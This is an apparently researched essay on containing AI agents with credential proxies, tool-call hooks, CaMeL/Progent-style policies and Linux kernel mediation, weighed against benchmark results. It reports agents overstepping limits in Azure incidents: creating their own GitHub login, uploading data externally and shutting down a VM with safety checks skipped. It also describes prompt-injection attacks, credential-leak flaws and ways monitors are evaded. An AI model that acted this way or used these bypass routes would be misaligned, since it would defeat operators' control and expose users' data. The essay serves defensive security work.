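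In *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents*, Abrams (2026) says microsegmentation binds policy to a cryptographic process identity that, unlike an IP address, an attacker can't easily fake. He says a process that the policy doesn't name has no route to the database. Abrams, a product marketing manager, wrote the article for Akamai, which sells a microsegmentation product, and the article contains no test results.

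The basic claim is plausible, since a process is more specific than an address. Binding policy to a process would help against a script that tries to contact a database directly. But an agent that can run commands may be able to start the approved client itself, and the connection would then come from an approved process.

Abrams also calls process-level rules a "silver bullet" for tool chaining, where an attacker gets an agent to combine two permitted tools, such as one that reads customer records and one that sends email. But by his own description both tools are on the approved list, so a rule about each process allows both connections. He also suggests keeping the environments that can send data out away from the main data stores. That would do more against such an attack, but it relies on the separation and would work with address-based rules too.

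### One `git push` with a credential handle

Many outside services don't accept a company's own identity documents and instead require a key that they issued themselves. Thakker says that where a service takes only static keys, a proxy is the only way to keep the key out of the agent. Microsoft applies this approach to all the tools in Azure SRE Agent's sandbox, so the tools can use credentials without ever holding them.

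Take the earlier example of a `git push`, here to one branch of one GitHub repository. The harness starts `git` inside the microVM. `git` asks for a login in its usual way, so Microsoft didn't have to modify it, and gets an opaque handle, a string that is worthless anywhere except at the egress proxy. `git` attaches the handle to its request. Before the proxy lets the request continue, it makes four checks:

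- The tool call that obtained the handle must still be running. If a script saves the handle and tries it later in the session, the proxy refuses.
- The request must go to the repository authorised for this call. The proxy won't fill in the handle for the organisation's other repositories or for a public page on GitHub, although the hostname may be the same.
- The operation must be the approved one. A handle for pushing one branch doesn't allow changes to the repository's settings.
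- The handle must be unused. It stops working once the request is complete.

The proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived credential only at that point. The credential never enters the microVM's files or memory, the tool's output, or the model's input.

All this requires a proxy that terminates TLS and can parse git's format. A push over HTTPS normally takes at least two requests, one to learn what the repository already contains and one to send the new commits. Microsoft doesn't specify whether one handle covers both requests or `git` receives a second handle.

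The handle works much like the capability that Hardy proposed for his compiler, and it limits what hostile code in the same sandbox can gain. A malicious script might copy the handle during the push and use it first, but it could only push to the same branch. It could still push a harmful commit there, since none of the four checks covers its content.

Two flaws in Amazon's software for Bedrock AgentCore show why it matters where the credential is kept. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports BeyondTrust's finding that untrusted input could run commands inside the sandbox and read the temporary credentials attached to it. The microVM isolation held, but the damage depended on how much the credentials allowed, and the attacker's activity could look like the application's own in Amazon's logs. BeyondTrust advises customers to attach credentials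 only where the code needs them and to keep their permissions narrow. Microsoft's design would have left no real credential in the sandbox to read, although the hostile commands could still have requested any operation the proxy allowed.

### The caller's authority as a ceiling

Because a team may share Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft sets up the environment for each caller before the model starts work. The caller's role determines which tools the harness offers, which memories the agent can read or change, and which credentials the proxy may add. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change how it behaves for others. Operators can manage shared tools and settings, but only administrators can approve high-privilege actions or delegate authority for them.

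Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. A request can use at most the permissions that the caller, the agent and the task have in common. For example, if an engineer may change the billing and search systems, the agent may change search and email, and the task concerns search, then the request can change only search. Routing the request through a shared memory or a more powerful account must not give it more permissions.

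Limiting a run to the caller's permissions directly addresses the confused deputy problem, as long as there is a caller. When an alert starts the agent, only the agent's own permissions limit the run, so someone must have set them low beforehand.

### Authorisation at the service

Some engineers would put most of the protection in the services the agent calls. Octopus Deploy, which makes software for releasing applications, argues there is little to contain until the model calls a tool. For a shared team agent with a specific job, most tools are thin layers over existing web services, which companies already know how to protect with logins, permissions and rate limits. On this view, the word "sandbox" distracts enterprises from controls they already have.

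The argument is strong for a tool that restarts a named server or looks up an order. It is weaker for an agent like Microsoft's, which writes scripts and runs them in a shell. Octopus Deploy itself accepts that generated scripts need a sandbox, because a script could do almost anything.

MCP is also moving towards ordinary authorisation at the tool's server. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes six changes to how the protocol uses OAuth and a related login standard. A typical deployment may involve a user, several clients and servers, and databases or other services behind them, so each server has to identify which authorisation system to trust.

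September 2026 guidance from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies the principle to data. It warns against giving an agent broad access and relying on instructions to make it show users only what they may see, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. Someone can get the agent to ignore those instructions. The company's existing access system should limit the query to the user's permissions and filter the results before they reach the model. If a person can't open a record in the normal application, an agent working for that person shouldn't be able to either.

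For example, a support employee who handles one region might ask an agent to summarise recent complaints. In the weak version, the database returns complaints from every region and the model is supposed to leave out those from other regions. In the recommended version, the database returns only complaints from the employee's region. A hidden instruction in one complaint can't extract a record from another region, because the model never received that record. The agent could still send the permitted records to the wrong place.

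The database can apply this filter only if each request carries the user's identity as well as the agent's. If every request comes from the same powerful account, the service has no basis for limiting the results.

### When the proxy signs for the wrong party

A proxy that adds a credential to any request it receives is a confused deputy, because hostile code can use the key through the proxy without stealing it. Thakker says such a proxy "doesn't remove an agent's authority" but concentrates it. He adds that agents sharing one credential behind the proxy look identical in the logs, and that putting a vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret.

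He would give each agent its own identity, the least privilege its job needs and a list of permitted destinations, without giving up proxies. NIST similarly wants delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions to work together against confused deputies, according to Biometric Update. Microsoft's handles supply several of these, provided the proxy checks the destination each time.

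Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in microVMs. Docker promises that developers' keys never enter the microVMs, because a proxy on the host adds the keys to outgoing requests. *CVE-2026-136998*, a notice dated 30 November 2026 from the security company Endor Labs, describes how an attacker could take the keys anyway, through a flaw found by the company's researcher Peyton Kennedy. Developers can install agent kits, which are packaged configurations from third parties. After a developer had approved a kit once, a later update to it could have the developer's real key sent to an attacker.

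SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw arose because Docker recorded the approved domains but didn't check the destination against them on later runs. The logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key, so the traffic looked normal. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. According to PCQuest, the disclosed demonstration used a test key and the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Docker fixed the flaw the same day in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved destinations for API keys and OAuth credentials.

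Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembering the result of an earlier check closely fits this case, because the approval stayed the same while the destination changed. Docker was missing Microsoft's destination check, but that check depends on the source of its list of approved destinations. If a third party can edit the list after approval, the proxy will enforce the attacker's version. Microsoft found a related gap in its own system, where an MCP server could quietly expand what it offered after it was connected.

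stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, a listing of known vulnerabilities, includes two more flaws in the same proxy from October 2026. One let code in the sandbox send its own credential alongside the one that the proxy added, which could place the request under an attacker's account, much as in the Claude Cowork case. The other could return real login tokens to the sandbox after a user completed a login. Three such flaws in two months suggest that this kind of proxy is hard to write correctly. They all come from one young product, though, and say little about how often other proxies fail.

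The system that signs identities and tokens is an even more valuable target. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors stole a signing key, forged tokens with it and took more than 60,000 emails from one US government agency. A forged token passes every check that relies on the signature. The guidance that NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed in September 2026 covers how to protect signing keys, restrict their use, revoke tokens and detect stolen ones. Those measures reduce the risk, but a company that replaces a hundred passwords with one issuer depends heavily on that issuer's security.

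Workload identities and exchanged tokens are also coarse. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that they identify a workload, a session or a token, not each tool call, and contain no rules about a call's arguments. It proposes authenticating every call against the person who most recently authorised the session. Microsoft's handles also work call by call, but somebody still has to write a rule for each operation that matters.

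### The GitHub login and the other Azure failures

This position best addresses the failure involving the expired GitHub token. If the proxy obtains and renews credentials outside the microVM, an expired token gives the agent no reason to build its own login. Microsoft considers the gap closed, but to close it completely, the proxy must also reject any credential it didn't supply. Otherwise, an agent that persuaded somebody to complete a login could still use the resulting credential. Docker's flaws in October show that a proxy can get this wrong.

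Credential controls would not have stopped the screenshot upload, because the text-recognition service was free and needed no credential. A network rule for the process that made the request, or a list of destinations attached to the task, could have blocked the upload, but either would have worked the same way as an ordinary allowlist.

The customer's secret would still have reached the agent's memory, because it was text in a file, not a login. Microsoft is testing a filter, separate from the handles, that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it. The position's longer-term answer is for programs to prove their identity and receive short-lived credentials. If the customer's programs had done this, the repository might not have contained a lasting secret.

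No control in this position would have stopped the virtual machine shutdown, because a handle for that one machine and operation would have passed all four of the proxy's checks. The proxy could have withheld the credential until all five safety checks were complete, but only if something outside the model had recorded them.

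## The case for enforcement inside the agent's process

An agent runs a safety check by making a tool call, so the harness can record which checks have finished. Azure SRE Agent's harness could have counted only three of the five checks as complete and blocked the virtual machine's shutdown until the other two were done. An egress proxy or a cloud service wouldn't have that count unless the harness sent it.

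The argument for putting checks inside the agent's process is that more information about each action is available there. When the model requests an action, the harness has the name of the tool, the arguments in separate fields, the identity of the user who started the session and a record of what the agent has done so far. Because the harness also passed the model everything it has read, it can track which parts came from the user and which from a stranger. If the action is a payment, an egress proxy has a request to the payment company, and the kernel has a request to open a connection.

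David Mytton argues for enforcement inside the agent's process in a commentary for SC Media. He is chief executive of Arcjet, a security company that sells this kind of control. He says a firewall can't determine whether an agent should have combined two pieces of customer data, and a gateway can inspect the traffic but doesn't have the business rule that makes an action safe. He expects most failures in production to look ordinary. For example, an agent might act on outdated information or show data to the wrong system while the model works normally.

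His argument is good, but business rules can also be applied outside the agent's process. A payment service can cap refunds itself, and a proxy that terminates TLS can read the amount in a request. The harness has the clearest advantage when a rule covers several systems, because a payment service, for example, can't detect that the agent read a stranger's email a minute earlier.

### How a hook works

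After the model replies, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments and then runs the tool. A hook is code that the harness calls between those two steps.

Prempti is an experimental tool that does this for Claude Code. The team behind Falco, a widely used program for detecting suspicious activity on servers, introduced it in May 2026. According to the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, the hook passes details such as the tool's name, the command or file path and the working directory to a rule engine. The engine returns one of three verdicts:

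- Allow: the harness runs the tool.
- Deny: the harness doesn't run the tool, and the agent receives a message explaining why.
- Ask: the harness waits for a person to approve or reject the call.

The rule engine can be a separate program. Prempti's runs as a service on the same machine, and the hook contacts it through a local socket. The harness still does the enforcing, because it waits for the verdict before it acts.

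An agent that is told why a call was denied can correct its request or continue with the rest of the task. The reason also gives the model information. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of where security controls for agents sit, cites an attack that extracts secrets by observing which calls a policy refuses.

On an unattended server, a harness that gets an "ask" verdict must either hold the call until somebody responds or deny it. Prempti also has a mode that logs verdicts without enforcing them, so an operator can see which ordinary calls a new rule would block.

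### A refund rule

Suppose a customer-support agent has a tool called `issue_refund`, which takes an order number, an amount and a recipient. The company could write this rule:

```
issue_refund(order, amount, recipient)
  allow  if recipient = payer(order) and refunded(order) + amount <= 100
  ask    if recipient = payer(order) and refunded(order) + amount <= price(order)
  deny   otherwise
```

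The engine tries the lines in order and stops at the first match. It looks up the payer, the price and any earlier refunds in the company's order database, so the model can't make them up.

Order 5120 cost $240, and the company has already refunded $30 because it arrived late. The agent reads a complaint about a scratched part and requests a $60 refund to the card that paid for the order. That would bring total refunds to $90, so the engine allows it.

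The agent then opens another message about the same order. This one contains hidden instructions, and the agent requests a $60 refund to a bank account named in the message. That account didn't make the payment, so neither of the first two lines applies and the engine denies the call. The harness tells the agent that refunds can only go to the account that paid, and the agent moves on. If the agent had named the right card, the total would have been $150, and the engine would have asked a person.

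The rule doesn't need to recognise the hidden instructions to block the second refund, and it would also block an honest mistake. It doesn't check whether the part was scratched.

### Checks written into the program

Around 2000, Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider at Cornell University developed a similar idea called the inlined reference monitor. Anderson's monitor is usually a separate layer, such as an operating system, that a program has to call. Erlingsson and Schneider's tool rewrote the program before it ran, inserting a check before every operation the policy covered. The checks could use the program's own concepts, which the operating system lacks. They could also record what the program had done, so a policy could forbid it from sending messages after it had read a private file.

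A dispatch hook has the same advantages and is easier to install, because a harness usually runs its tools from one place in its code. But Erlingsson and Schneider inserted checks throughout the program they wanted to constrain, whereas a hook adds them only to the harness. A script that the agent writes and runs contains no checks. An inlined monitor also works only if the program can't skip or alter the inserted code, which is a concern for any harness that shares a machine with model-written code.

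### Progent: permissions that narrow during a run

A company can write the refund rule by hand because the tool has one purpose. An agent with access to email, files and a messaging service may get a different task every time, and nobody can write a separate policy for each. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy and uses ordinary software to enforce it.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool, depending on the arguments. A rule can compare numbers, require a value from a list or match a text pattern. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it tells the agent why it blocked a call and suggests trying another way to finish the task.

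Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model that maintains the policy proposes three more tools, to read email, look up the Slack account and send a Slack message. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, `alice`, the policy limits Slack messages to that name.

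One of the recent emails contains hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

The hidden instructions could also have fooled the model that maintains the policy, because it reads the results of tool calls too. Progent therefore checks every proposed change with a solver, a program that decides logical formulas. The solver checks whether the new policy would allow any tool call that the old one would refuse. If not, the change narrows the policy and takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it expands the policy and needs approval.

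In the example, adding the three tools was an expansion, and limiting Slack messages to `alice` was a narrowing. Adding permission to send email would have been another expansion. This guarantees that the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals, however badly the model has been misled.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents handle banking, travel, Slack messages and office work while attackers plant instructions in the data they read. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agent completed about as many tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate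 ones.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies when the guarantee effectively didn't apply. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time when the policy stayed fixed after the first draft, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which is manageable for a person at a desk. An agent on an unattended server has to either refuse expansions, and perhaps fail at its task, or approve them automatically and lose the guarantee.

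Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because booking a hotel was the agent's job. Progent also doesn't control what the agent writes in its answers.

### Progent against attackers who adapt

The original tests used mostly fixed attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain why such tests are weak in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. For most of twelve published defences that relied on the model or on detecting hostile text, developers had reported almost no successful attacks. When other researchers designed attacks for each defence, the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the twelve. A fixed rule about tool calls is probably harder to defeat, because it can refuse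 a call even after an attacker has persuaded the model to make it.

Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent, including text telling the policy model to allow every tool, and these raised attack success only slightly. Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent independently with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A hand-written attack aimed at Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the benchmark's standard attacks. They describe this as one small result with a weak model and a single attack template.

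*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test of ten defences with five models. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only feedback on whether earlier versions had worked. Progent resisted the attacks well, but it lowered the agent's task completion rate by up to 7 percentage points when there was no attack.

| Test | Agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
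|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, by Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, by Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, by Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% |
| Adaptive attacks, by Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% |

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks work best when the user tells the agent to take its instructions from outside text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precisely specified kinds of task. With Progent, the rate was at most 11% for all three kinds. One reason is that, on many of the vague tasks, Progent's policy allowed only tools that read data. This is safe, but it prevents the agent from carrying out a to-do list.

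*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool result might cause the update mechanism to loosen those policies. The solver catches every such attempt, but that only helps if whoever approves policy expansions refuses the bad ones.

### CaMeL: a plan from the user and labels on the data

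Progent lets the model read hostile text but limits what the model can then do. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, keeps that text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and then proposes an extension.

CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan for the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

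Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him there is a meeting at 3pm. The privileged model writes a three-step plan: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. If somebody has posted instructions in the channel to delete a user's account, only the quarantined model reads them. It can return a value for the address, but it can't add a step to the plan.

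An attacker could still post a false address for Bob, and the plan would then run as written and send the message to the wrong person. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. The false address would be labeled as coming from the channel. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, and returns allow or deny with a reason. One policy could block sending to any address that came from a source strangers can write to. Another could block sending a document to anyone its label doesn't list as a reader.

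In the refund case, the rule had to look up the correct recipient. With labels, the company could instead require that the recipient come from the order database, whichever tool the agent used to send the money.

According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of its published results, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3 as the model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. It used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Tokens are the units of text that models process and providers charge for.

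### What later work found about CaMeL

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced the completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL completes half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks when its policy checks are turned on. That is a much larger drop than the one from 84% to 77%, though banking is only one part of the benchmark. A likely reason is that some banking tasks ask the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. A policy against paying recipients named in untrusted files would block real bills as well as an attacker's.

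Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks labels. When a secret condition determines whether a program changes a variable, CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the change happens, but an unchanged value reveals just as much about the secret. A retry loop outside the tracked part of the system can also leak one bit of information with each attempt. They built an alternative in which every value carries a label through every operation, and used software to check the proof that untrusted or secret data can influence the program's other results only through marked exceptions. An agent built this way resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off.

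Some work doesn't suit a plan written in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that if the required steps are in untrusted data, the privileged model can't plan them without reading that data. The plan can contain conditions and loops, so an agent could restart a server if the log shows a certain error. But an agent investigating an unfamiliar fault often doesn't know its third step until it has read the result of the second, and that result may be a log entry that a customer's program wrote.

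CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists CaMeL's three main gaps for business use as trust in the initial prompt, manipulated outputs and side channels (indirect leaks, such as through the time an operation takes). In Anthropic's phishing exercise, CaMeL's privileged model would have treated the employee's prompt as trusted and probably planned the theft. CaMeL's labels could still have stopped the theft if the credentials file had a label that kept its contents inside the company.

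CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so it has no natural way to state a rule about a whole task, and it may find a violation only after hours of work. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues turns the plan into a diagram of every order in which the steps could run, then checks it before the first tool call. Under one of their rules, an agent may not cut a computer off from the network without approval from the incident response team. If some route through the plan skips the approval, the software reports that route, and the privileged model can add the missing step. The method may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

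*AgentDyn* (2026) tested existing defences on more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo's, and nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks struggled. These results are probably a better guide for an agent that repairs cloud systems than results from tasks with a known sequence of steps.

FIDES, a related design, also labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness. According to Garby and colleagues, it has a proof for one fixed kind of agent loop, unlike CaMeL, and it can let through values with few possible answers, such as yes or no, because an attacker can do little with them. AgentSpec, another related design, lets operators write rules that correct an action or have the agent reconsider it, in addition to the usual responses of allow, deny and ask, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences.

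### Products that companies can install

Commercial products mostly use rules closer to the refund example than to CaMeL. Help Net Security's *Arcjet brings security controls and audit trails to AI agents* describes what Arcjet calls guards, which developers add to an agent through common agent frameworks. The guard returns a decision before an action runs, and the application can then stop the action, ask a person or explain the refusal to the agent. The rules can limit refunds, restrict who an email tool may write to, and confine a web tool to approved addresses.

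Arcjet's rules are written in Rego and run on Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. Security staff can change the rules without releasing a new version of the application. The guards can also check results after a call, for example to remove personal data before the model reads it. The SANS Institute and AWS would rather have the database withhold records the user may not see, but checking results is useful when sensitive text appears where no access rule covers it. The article includes no tests of how well the product works.

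Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit makes a rule-based decision on every tool call, scans tool descriptions and checks MCP servers. It can also run outside the agent's process. Toyoda and colleagues ran its enforcement module as a gateway between the harness and its tool servers. A gateway keeps the rules away from the agent's code, but it handles only the requests that pass through it, and it lacks the session's history unless the harness sends it.

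### The declared command and the program it starts

Prempti's main weakness, which its developers acknowledge, is that it checks the tool call as the agent declares it, not what happens afterwards. If an agent writes a harmful program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti's rules apply to the commands that compile and start the program, but neither command shows what the program does once it is running.

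The same problem affects any hook in front of a shell. Shi and colleagues placed enforcement at tool calls because all of an agent's effects on the outside world pass through them. The arguments to `issue_refund` describe its effect almost completely, but the argument to a tool that runs shell commands may be only the name of a script. Toyoda and colleagues class Progent, CaMeL, FIDES and AgentSpec as in-process controls, and their measurements confirm that such controls miss actions that don't pass through the harness's dispatcher.

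Even a short command can do something its name doesn't suggest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which required approval for many commands that could send data out but not for one network diagnostic command. Instructions hidden in a code file could make Claude Code use that command to leak keys from a developer's machine through name lookups. The rule failed because its author had to know every side effect of every permitted command and missed this one.

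The usual reply is that a hook is meant to work alongside other controls. The CNCF describes Prempti as a complement to sandboxing and recommends Falco's kernel monitoring for what programs do after they start. Shi and colleagues likewise call Progent one layer among several. In this setup, the hook decides whether a $60 refund should go to a given account, and a sandbox limits what a script can reach.

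This reply is sound, but it narrows the claim. An agent with a dozen narrow tools and no shell could get most of its protection from hooks. If an agent writes and runs its own programs, the sandbox has to contain the damage, and hooks add rules for the actions that still go through named tools.

### What hooks could have done in the Azure cases

A hook would have been a weak defence in the GitHub login case. To write a rule against starting a login or saving a token, someone would have had to anticipate those actions, as with a proxy rule. The agent might also have been able to alter the hook, because it shared a filesystem with the harness.

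Whether the hook could have stopped the screenshot upload depends on how the agent sent the image. If the agent used a web tool with the address as an argument, a list of approved addresses would have stopped the upload. If it wrote a script to do the upload, the hook would have received only the command that started the script.

The filter for tool output that Microsoft is testing is suited to the agent's process, because the file with the customer's secret passed through the harness on its way to the model. The filter would have worked only if it had recognised the text as a secret.

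Enforcement inside the agent's process improves most on the earlier positions in the case of the virtual machine shutdown. If the harness had kept a count of completed checks, a hook would have refused the shutdown regardless of what the agent remembered about similar cases. But the hook would have needed to cover every way the agent could shut down a machine, including a script that called Azure directly. Microsoft's approval policy failed because it didn't cover every way.

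## The case for mediation in the operating-system kernel

A script that calls Azure directly bypasses the harness's hook, but it still has to go through the kernel. A process must make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to a server, and the kernel either carries out the operation or refuses it. This applies whether the request came from a tool call, a script the agent wrote earlier or a program that the script compiled. An operator can therefore protect a key file with one kernel rule instead of listing every command that could read it.

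Microsoft recently closed a gap of the kind such lists leave. A hook in Azure SRE Agent blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still perform it through another channel. Microsoft also cites a public disclosure in which someone steered a coding agent into reading a system file, where it found a live API key. Many ordinary programs can read that file, but all of them must open it through the kernel.

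The kernel can also treat `git` and a script in the same microVM differently, which the microVM's boundary can't. For local operations, the kernel comes closest to meeting Anderson's first requirement, that the system always invoke the check. It doesn't meet his third, because Linux is too large to verify completely.

### Four kernel mechanisms

Linux offers several ways to restrict a process. They differ in how much information is available when the check runs.

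| Mechanism | What it can inspect | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| seccomp | The number of the system call and the values passed with it in the processor's registers | A type of system call, or a call with particular numeric values |
| Landlock | The file or network operation that a restricted process requests | File access beyond a permitted set, and some network operations and signals to other processes |
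| Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks | The kernel's own record of the file, program or connection, and the process making the request | That particular operation |
| eBPF | Whatever is available where the operator attaches the program | The operation, if attached to an LSM hook |

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at each system call. It can allow the call, return an error, kill the process or pass the decision to a supervising program. Any process that the restricted one starts inherits the filter. Docker applies such a filter to containers by default. Filtering reduces the amount of kernel code a program can reach, but the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that it isn't a sandbox, and developers need other mechanisms for rules about files or the flow of information.

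Landlock lets a process restrict its own access without needing administrator rights. A harness could use Landlock to restrict each tool before starting it. Recent versions cover TCP and UDP connections as well as files. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* advises programs to check which version is running and drop the restrictions an older kernel doesn't support. A harness that does this may protect less on a server with an older kernel.

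LSM hooks are points in the kernel's code where it calls a security module to check an operation before carrying it out. Landlock uses them, as does AppArmor, an older system for confining programs. eBPF lets operators load their own small programs into the kernel, which verifies them first. An eBPF program can observe what a process does when attached to a tracepoint, a place where the kernel reports events, and can also block operations when attached to an LSM hook.

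### One file access

The Vector Institute's *Runtime security for AI agents* describes Vigil, a tool that restricts agents through LSM hooks. Suppose Vigil is protecting a file of cloud credentials, and an agent's script tries to open it through a link with a harmless name.

1. The script makes the system call for opening a file. It puts the call's number in a register, along with the address in its own memory where it has written the file's name.
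2. A seccomp filter, if there is one, checks the number and the address. It can't follow the address to read the name, so it could only refuse all such calls or let this one through.
3. The kernel copies the name into its own memory and follows the link to the actual file.
4. Before opening the file, the kernel reaches the LSM hook for opening files. Vigil's eBPF program compares the file's path with a list of blocked paths and returns an error.
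5. The script receives the error and never gets an open file to read from.

Checking the name earlier, while it is still in the script's memory, would be less safe. A supervising program could read a harmless name and approve the call, and then another thread of the script could replace the name before the kernel read it. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. seccomp filters avoid it by never reading the program's memory. A supervisor that needs the name can copy it first, open the file itself and hand the open file to the script. The LSM hook doesn't need this workaround because it runs after the kernel has resolved the name and just before the kernel opens that file.

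The hook also runs before the operation takes effect. If it refuses a deletion, the file survives and the program can try something else. An eBPF program that reacts after the event can have the process killed, but by then the file may be gone or the first data may have left the server. Killing the process is still useful against a hostile program, which could respond to an error by trying another route. A seccomp filter can kill the process before the system call executes.

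eBPF can block actions only if the operator has enabled it as a security module when the server starts. ActPlane, the system described next, includes a test for this, according to Docs.rs' *Crate actplane_bpf*.

### What developers ask of coding agents

ActPlane, a research system that Zheng, Wu and colleagues published in June 2026, lets agents write rules that the kernel enforces. To find out what such rules would have to cover, the researchers studied 64 popular code repositories that contain instruction files for coding agents. They extracted 2,116 statements and classed 1,361 as policies, meaning statements that require, forbid or set a condition on something the agent does. Language models did most of the sorting, and people checked a sample of 100 statements.

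| What a check would need | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An understanding of the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | Never push to the main branch |
| The order of several events, or where data came from | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

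Vaughan (2026), in *ActPlane and the OS-Level Policy Gap*, misreads this study as finding that 83% of 607 policies require enforcement by the operating system. In the study, the 83% is a share of all 1,361 policies. It includes the 38% that depend on the contents of files, which ActPlane doesn't check and which Zheng and colleagues say ordinary code-checking tools handle better. The 607 are the policies in the last two rows of the table, about 45% of the total, and Zheng and colleagues class all of them as enforceable by the operating system.

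Some of the policies classed as "enforceable" could also be enforced outside the operating system. GitHub, for example, can itself refuse a push to the main branch. The policies are rules for software development, so they are weak evidence of what an operator would forbid an agent with production credentials to do. When Zheng and colleagues translated the 607 policies into ActPlane's language, network operations accounted for less than 1% of the operations the rules checked.

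The study does give a good reason to involve the agent in writing rules. Of the policies that a system could check, only about a quarter named the commands and files they applied to. The kernel can't determine from "Run all the tests" which program runs the tests, but an agent that has read the repository usually can.

### How an agent declares a rule

A rule in ActPlane's language might look like this:

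```
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule tests-before-push:
  kill exec "git" "push"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "**/*.py"
    because "Run pytest after your last edit, then push."
```

The first line attaches the label `AGENT` to Claude Code's process, and every process it starts inherits the label. The rule then kills any `git push` from those processes unless `pytest`, a program that runs tests, has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. The rule acts when `git` starts, so killing the process immediately should still prevent the push.

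A rule can also use `block`, which stops the operation before it happens, or `notify`, which lets it continue and sends the agent a message. In the 607 translated policies, 66% of the clauses only notified the agent, 29% blocked an operation and 5% killed a process.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did the translation using GPT-5.5. All 607 results compiled, and only two needed a second attempt. The average cost was under 3 cents per rule, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer to write one. A rule that compiles can still be too broad or too narrow, and this caused most of the errors in the later tests.

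### Labels that follow data and processes

Labels let a rule depend on earlier events. Suppose an operator labels a file of keys and forbids any process with that label from connecting to an outside address. A script reads the file and gets the label, then copies the keys into `notes.txt`, which gets the label too. An hour later, another program reads `notes.txt`, gets the label and tries to connect to an outside server. The kernel blocks the connection, even though that program never opened the original file.

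Labels spread when a process starts another, reads or writes a file, or uses a network connection. They normally don't disappear, because the kernel can't determine whether a program still has the data. ActPlane stores each object's labels as bits in a 64-bit number, so it can combine two sets in a single step without searching a log of past events.

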